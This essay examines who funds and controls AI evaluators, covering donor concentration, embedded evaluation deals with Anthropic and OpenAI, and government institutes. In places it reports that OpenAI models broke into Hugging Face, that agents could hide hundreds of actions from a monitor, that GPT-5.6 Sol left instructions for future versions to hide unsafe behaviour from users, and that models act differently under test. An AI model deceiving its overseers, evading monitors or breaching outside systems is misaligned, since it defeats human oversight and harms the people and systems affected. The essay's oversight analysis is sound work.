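Donor funding protects an evaluator's freedom only if the evaluator can afford to lose any one donor, and Epoch AI probably can't. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Most of the money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and funded mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants to Epoch AI since June 2022 add up to about $47.8 million, including $22,732,096 in October 2026. The other gifts with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million. On these figures, Coefficient Giving has given roughly 96% of the money, although they leave out small donations and Epoch AI's income from contracts.

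Concentration of funding is a problem for the whole field. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving directs 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research, which is closely linked to evaluation. The estimate is rough. The essay uses the same figure, $336 million, for both AI safety grants since 2017 and grants to all causes since 2011, and it can't be both. But Coefficient Giving doesn't dispute that funding is concentrated, and it published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders". The ICML study of system cards found a similar concentration among the funders of outside evaluators.

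The field suddenly lost a big donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. That left the field more dependent on Coefficient Giving.

Some donors make much smaller grants. Founders Pledge made three grants for AI evaluation in the first half of 2026, totaling $763,000. The smallest, $63,000, went to the EvalEval Coalition, whose shared data format lets people compare results across models and companies. Coefficient Giving's October grant to Epoch AI was about thirty times that total.

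Grants also end. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It still spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. These revenue figures probably exaggerate the drop in funding, because American non-profits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year a donor promises it. Redwood had enough in reserve to carry on, but a smaller group might not have. The founder of Coordinal Research, an independent AI safety platform, wrote a post-mortem in May 2026 after Coefficient Giving declined his request for $1 million. He described a field with "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them", and said he had lived on his savings during six-month grant cycles.

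METR has avoided relying on a few donors better than most evaluators. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $1.5 million to METR's parent organisation in 2022 but is not among the donors METR now names. METR doesn't disclose how much most of its donors gave, so readers can't tell whether one or two of them provide most of the money. Epoch AI depends far more on a single donor, but readers can work out how much.

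Large donors also influence which questions evaluators ask, even if they never interfere with the answers. METR studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, and its supporters include several funds that worry about catastrophic risks. A donor more concerned about the working conditions of data labellers would presumably have built a different organisation. Coefficient Giving does more than choose between applicants. In a May 2026 job advertisement, it described finding gaps in the field, recruiting founders and creating organisations to fill those gaps, and it expected a single new employee to direct more than $30 million in their first year.

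### Donors, evaluators and companies share a social circle

Many of the people who fund, staff and run evaluators know each other through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charitable giving where it will do the most good. The movement took up AI risk early. Many of its members went to work for AI companies, and others set up grant-makers and evaluators.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces these connections for the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had just said in an open letter that AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a fellow at a Georgetown research centre, and AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, and he co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman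 describes all of these organisations except OpenAI as part of effective altruism's funding network. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former chief operating officer who had earlier advised Transluce, another evaluator.

A shared career path is weak evidence of bias, because the pool of qualified evaluators is so small. Still, the overlap makes it harder to offend a friend, a former employer or a future funder. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the people who investigate its grants are "often closely tied" to other funders and grantees. It requires them to list family, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors who might create a conflict of interest. The list helps Coefficient Giving manage its own decisions, but it doesn't help readers judge an evaluator's report.

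Coefficient Giving's closest tie to an AI company is to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that he had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants since joining Anthropic, but it also found no mechanism that would stop him from doing so.

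SaferAI is a small test of whether such ties soften an evaluator's judgement. The same essay identifies SaferAI's main funder as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and has an observer's seat on its board. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on its ratings method. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, but has lowered its score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also put Anthropic first, so the ranking doesn't look like a favour. The lower scores and the matching ranking don't rule out a milder bias, such as choosing criteria that suit a company whose way of thinking the raters share.

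### The dispute over METR's ties to Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators. Anthropic agreed to host METR for eight weeks. In a long post on X, Kevin Bass, who writes a Substack newsletter, then accused METR of a conflict of interest and called for a congressional investigation. The post had drawn nearly five million views by the time Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos did not check Bass's claims.

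Bass argued that Moskovitz owns part of Anthropic and that his wealth funds Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. In Bass's view, METR's reviews of Anthropic therefore raise the value of the shares that ultimately fund METR. He found those reviews suspiciously positive. He also claimed that the same money funds alarming journalism about AI through grants to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and that the coverage makes Anthropic look more important.

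Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is large. Forbes reported that he and Tuna moved it into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and later estimated it at up to 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at the May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because a foundation with Anthropic shares can give away more money if Anthropic does well.

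The last link in the chain, from Coefficient Giving to METR, is much weaker. METR's list of donors names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, though it ends with "many others". Bass could have made a better-documented case with Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR thanks for recommending grants to it. Even so, METR has published vulnerabilities it found in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, so it has not only praised the company.

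METR states in its conflict-of-interest policy, quoted by Protos, that it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". This addresses the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but not the issue of donors who own part of Anthropic.

Bak-Coleman made a more careful version of the argument in November, using METR's own policy. The policy tells staff to write down the full details of any conflict of interest among the people working on a risk assessment, then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment after reading them. Bak-Coleman asks the same question about the whole network of billionaires, companies, charities and evaluators. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and the charity was "Carboniferous Giving",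 and doubts that a non-profit standing between the two would reassure anyone. He is less concerned with whether any one person is biased than with whether the public can regard the arrangement as legitimate.

He stretches the test, which METR wrote for the staff on a particular assessment. The oil comparison is also inexact, because Moskovitz is one investor among many and doesn't run Anthropic. But a reasonable person would probably want to know that some of an evaluator's donors hold shares in the company under review, and how much those donors gave. METR could disclose this by publishing the size of each large gift, as Epoch AI does, and by naming the donors with a known stake in the company at the front of each assessment.

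## The case for evaluators invited or hired by the companies

Companies can show evaluators far more than they would show the public. METR used such access for its Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report concluded that AI agents inside the four companies studied plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without any human knowing. METR probably could not have reached that conclusion from system cards.

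METR then studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it worked with Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders struggle to tell how fast AI research is moving because most of it happens inside frontier companies.

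A company can also let evaluators in now, without waiting for a law. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a policy non-profit that wants governments to license evaluators. He told CNBC (2026) that companies would find it "really difficult" to work out how to deal with evaluators on their own, but that "it's a muscle worth developing in the interim".

Another argument is that, in fairness, the people who profit from a risky product should pay for someone to check it. Anthropic gave a more practical reason when it agreed to pay Accenture, a consulting firm, for evaluation. It cited the "importance and urgency of this work" and said there was no settled way to fund independent evaluators. In the long term, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources instead.

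Companies have selfish reasons to invite outsiders too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside testers check the company's safety claims and also protect it against blind spots. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, said in Global Security Mag that models going rogue are a business risk, and that companies seeing oversight only as a drag on innovation are forgetting this.

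### From a summer pilot to the White House

Outsiders had already worked inside OpenAI in the summer, under tight restrictions. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not disclose the redactions.

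On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", NDTV's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. Researchers had recently left Anthropic and voiced fears about the threat from AI. Amodei also pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day, promising evaluators "employee-like access".

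Amodei had asked for a slowdown, but AI companies soon promoted evaluators as a way to keep AI safe without one. That may help explain why a White House that opposed new safety rules supported the idea so quickly.

On September 29, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards that the companies agreed to set up:

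- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, so each company picks its own evaluator and negotiates what they will examine. The reports go to the company's board, and a company could presumably honour all four layers without publishing anything.

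Companies and evaluators were already bargaining over the details. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also worried that an evaluator's staff might take what they had learned to a rival. On October 14, METR published its own proposal, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

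### METR's team inside Anthropic

METR has six people at Anthropic for eight weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. METR takes no payment for the work.

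Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Most of Anthropic's evaluators will get less. The company is building three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
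- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- The third adds employee-like access, and only METR has it.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may then expand SecureBio's access and its right to publish. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into.

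A lot depends on how narrow the categories for redaction turn out to be. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed began earlier and under a separate arrangement, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than they ideally would. McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That's a reasonable argument, but it would justify a great many redactions, because almost any good evidence about why a company's models are improving so quickly is useful to its rivals.

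The size of the team is another problem. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

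Krell is probably right that six people can't cover the whole company, but they can still be useful if they can choose where to look and the company can't predict where that will be. Employee-level access makes that possible, unlike a fixed list of documents.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

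OpenAI said the evaluators would get some of the same resources as its own researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs". These could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. What each evaluator actually gets varies a lot. Apollo has the most detailed terms, and the other three agreements are as follows:

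- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can test checkpoints, read records from training and monitoring, and set its own priorities within that run. It may also do a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two sides have yet to agree on what that would cover.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training. It gets selected public and unreleased models, test results, related documents and access to some researchers. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access.
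- Goodfire will send researchers who specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They will monitor training runs and help to debug them, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire agreement looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but it is unusual for an auditor's client to have recently wanted to buy it.

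METR got employee-level access at one company but was limited to a single training run at OpenAI. It had proposed a broad survey to OpenAI, which acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive." Because the evaluator was the same in both cases, the difference must come largely from the companies.

METR is also the only one of the four that clearly takes no fee. Apollo's normal policy is to charge a fair market price, so OpenAI is presumably paying for Apollo's work. OpenAI has also promised Apollo and Transluce the computing power and tools they need for their tests.

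### What Apollo agreed to

Apollo will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Its subject is whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
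3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Each will set out its methods, its conclusions and any questions Apollo could not assess.

These claims are worth testing. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them.

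For the assessment, Apollo can see the relevant code and datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the models' available reasoning and the rewards they received. It can also query intermediate checkpoints. But its access covers only the agreed claims, specified models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

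OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because it dislikes the finding. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and how far readers can check them. A report could therefore state a damaging conclusion while leaving out most of the evidence for it.

Conversations with employees come with tighter conditions. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

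Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that the monitors failed for a week during internal use. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or if Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records. If the failure involved a model outside the agreed scope, Apollo might never see those records and could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an employee's statement. The attestation rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from one employee's misunderstanding, and an ordinary auditor would also want to corroborate a remark before publishing it. But OpenAI controls much of the material Apollo would need to do so.

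Apollo itself called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

### Accenture, Vals AI and the market for evaluation

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is the clearest example of a company hiring its evaluator. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported at the time that they would have employee-like access. By mid-October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

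Accenture has a second business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation fee, but a damaging report might also put off the businesses it is trying to persuade to use Claude, so it has two reasons to hope that it finds nothing serious.

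Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" But he also said the field needs "a viable business model", because someone has to pay for the work.

Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that builds benchmarks of how well models do industry-specific tasks, may have found a way to earn money without depending on any one developer. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Knowing which model does a job best is worth money to businesses that buy AI as well as to developers, so a company like Vals AI could in principle annoy one developer and still have customers. For now, donors are at least as generous as investors, judging by the commitments METR announced the same month.

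Insurers could also create demand for evaluation by charging more to customers that refuse it. They probably have a stronger interest in accurate findings than developers do, because an insurer that underestimates a risk pays for the mistake. The AI Underwriting Company, a donor to AVERI, is already involved in the field.

Customers and insurers care mainly about the losses they would bear, though. A bank that buys a chatbot wants to know whether it gives wrong answers or leaks data. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so no buyer had a reason to inspect them. OpenAI's liability insurer might have had a reason, but it would have had little reason to publish what it found. Customers and insurers will probably pay for tests of finished products long before they pay for someone to read a developer's incident records.

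### The company sets the terms

Researchers compared OpenAI's announcement with what Altman had promised two months earlier. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate, approves individual team members in many cases, and has given each evaluator different terms. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought the evaluators well chosen, but made what may be the most important criticism, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

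Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

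Evaluators usually get too little time as well. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model before release in five business days but got only four, so it had to test less than planned. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

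Even an evaluator that refuses a company's money, as METR does, depends on the company to sign the next contract. With engagements of six weeks, eight weeks or four months, the company has to make that decision again within months.

Defenders can point out that the terms improved quickly in 2026. In the summer, METR and Redwood could not tell readers that OpenAI had redacted anything. By November, Apollo had the right to explain how a redaction affected its conclusions, and METR could argue with Anthropic's redactions in public. Evaluators won these concessions by bargaining, without any law. But they bargained while the Hugging Face breach was fresh and the companies badly needed outside approval. They may find it harder to keep these terms once the publicity fades.

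### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

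OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them, which turned out to be true.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Someone who helps an evaluator investigate a breach has to handle sensitive information and decide how much to share, so the employees could have broken a rule while doing work they thought the company wanted. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised.

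The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to evaluators. If that fear is widespread, an embedded evaluator will hear less, however good its contract is. One could defend OpenAI's list of approved contacts because employees on it at least have clear permission to talk. But an employee who isn't on the list and knows about a problem that management doesn't want to discuss has good reason to keep quiet.

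All three former employees saw the November agreements as a retreat. Balesni recalled that, the week he left, evaluators were haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised much more. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

### Who has to prove what

Other critics doubt that better contracts would solve the problem. CNBC reports that some compare the current system, in which AI companies and their partners write the rules, to letting drug companies sell medicines without a regulator's clearance. A drug company normally has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. An AI company can keep training and releasing models while invited evaluators work, and nothing changes unless they find something alarming and can publish enough of it to persuade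 people. On this view, voluntary evaluation leaves the public to prove that the models are dangerous, using evidence that the company controls.

The company also gains credibility before the evaluators have found anything, because readers may well assume that outsiders with access would have reported any serious problem. OpenAI announced its agreements at about the time that California's attorney general sued it, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR's study of research speed came out as Anthropic prepared to sell its shares to the public.

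A test that finds no problem is weak evidence that none exists. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results are a good guide to a model's behavior outside the test, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognize tests. Krell wrote that security audits typically produce real findings in the areas the auditors had time to reach, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

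The design of Apollo's assessment answers part of this objection. Its four claims assert that OpenAI's models and safeguards are sound, and Apollo has to list the questions it could not assess, so the report should show any gaps in the evidence. That is closer to how a regulator treats a drug company than a general search for problems would be. The main difference is that if Apollo finds that a claim lacks support, nothing in the published terms obliges OpenAI to stop using the model, and the White House accord calls only for a board committee to make sure the company fixes the problems.

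Evaluators' findings can also strengthen the case for putting the burden on companies. Using data that only Anthropic could provide, METR found that the company's progress had doubled in speed, which alarmed people who are now calling for new regulation. Anthropic let METR publish the finding even though it was hardly flattering. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed California's new laws on licensed evaluators. Trump, by contrast, has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and treats outside evaluators as part of it. Much of the disagreement over voluntary evaluation is therefore a political one about whether it makes binding rules more likely or gives governments an excuse to put them off.

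## The case for government institutes

A government can require companies to give evaluators access, which donors and contractors cannot do. It can also use taxes to fund an institute for years at a time and staff it with people cleared to read classified material. A public institute has no fees to lose if it reports something a company would rather hide.

Car safety is a familiar precedent for government testing. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies, shares the results and sets national standards, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* cites a study of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that public bodies, or auditors they appoint, tend to do more of the auditing where risks are high and the information is sensitive. Tests of whether a model could help someone engineer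 a pathogen fit that description. The study also found that too much public involvement can make auditing less efficient.

Britain, the United States and the EU each have a public body that evaluates advanced models, but only the EU's can legally demand access to them.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't specify the period, but if the money were spread over four years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by half. Brundage and colleagues put its technical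 staff at more than 100.

The institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it tests companies' models by agreement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the institute is influential anyway. (Transformer, an AI policy publication, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.) The institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities the institute found.

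Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on governments' assessments as uncommon and limited. Readers who learn of the institute's findings from a system card get the company's account of them.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names since the start of 2025. It was the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that in September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

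Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government loan brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million. Transformer estimated that the UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff as the centre. The administration has asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, partly to speed up the worldwide adoption of American AI, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

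NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an unusual task for a neutral tester.

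OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since the Biden administration. In 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. It published its assessments of models until the White House intervened in June 2026.

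### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office had 140 staff before enforcement of the new AI Act rules began, and fewer than a third of them worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission was adding staff when enforcement started in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

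Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. Its powers escalate, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

1. The office can demand documents, including a company's reports on its models and summaries of its training data.
2. If the documents aren't enough, or its scientific panel raises an alert about a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model. It can appoint members of the panel to do this and ask for access to the source code.
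3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the market.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

None of the powers Christoph describes requires the AI Office to publish what it finds. But when the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms, it opened cases within months and published preliminary findings. Those cases led to no fines in the first year, and the team behind them had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition law. Christoph considers the AI Office badly under-resourced by comparison and cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for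 supervising general-purpose models alone.

### How public bodies pay other evaluators

Public money also reaches evaluators outside government. The UK institute runs a £5 million Challenge Fund that gives up to £200,000 per project for AI security research, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. METR has received a donation from the UK institute and has a contract with the European AI Office.

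Government institutes can also give evaluators help other than money. The UK institute publishes Inspect, a software tool for building and running tests, which saves smaller groups from writing their own. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* suggests that institutes could also accredit evaluators, take on some of their legal liability and negotiate access for them. Negotiating access seems the most valuable of these, because a government has much more to bargain with than a small non-profit that a company has offered four days with a model.

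Government evaluators are less self-sufficient than their budgets suggest, because private money also supports their work. The UK and US institutes, for example, used donor-funded problems in their 2024 tests.

### The Oxford proposal for dividing the work

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* is a memo from January 2025 about who should write tests of AI models, which is a separate job from running them. Its 15 authors include staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK institute, all of which could gain work or influence from its advice. It describes four approaches:

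- A government institute writes the test itself. It can use classified information and is independent of the companies, but the work is expensive and does little to help other evaluators grow.
- An institute writes the test with experts it hires. It gains their skills and has to spend time coordinating them.
- An outside group writes the test on a grant from a public body, a foundation or an AI company. This suits experiments and lets several groups repeat each other's work, but the funder has less control over quality.
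- An AI company writes the test. It has the expertise and the model, and an interest in a reassuring result.

The memo promises nine criteria for choosing among these, though its list numbers eight:

- how rare the expertise on the risk is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgent the test is
- how important it is to prevent the harm, since the writer's incentives matter more when the stakes are high
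- how much access to the model the writer needs
- how much the test costs to develop
- how much technical skill the method takes
- how easily a public body could check that the test works

Officials would first use the criteria to identify who can write a given test, then choose among those candidates by speed and independence. The last criterion, whether outsiders can easily tell a good test from a bad one, matters most for companies, because a company's conflict of interest does less damage when bad tests are easy to spot.

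One of the memo's examples is a test of whether a model will give detailed instructions for making an advanced biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to write such a test, some of the information may be classified, and the harm from such a weapon could be enormous. The testers also need deep access to the model so they can try hard to get past its safeguards. A university team would probably lack access to the classified information. The developer has the model but profits from a reassuring result. The memo concludes that public bodies should write this test in-house.

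The answer is different for tests that measure only whether a model helps people use public information to make a weapon. Researchers can measure this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. These tests require biology experts but no classified data and little special access, so the memo recommends paying several outside groups to write them, and perhaps requiring companies to write some that others can verify.

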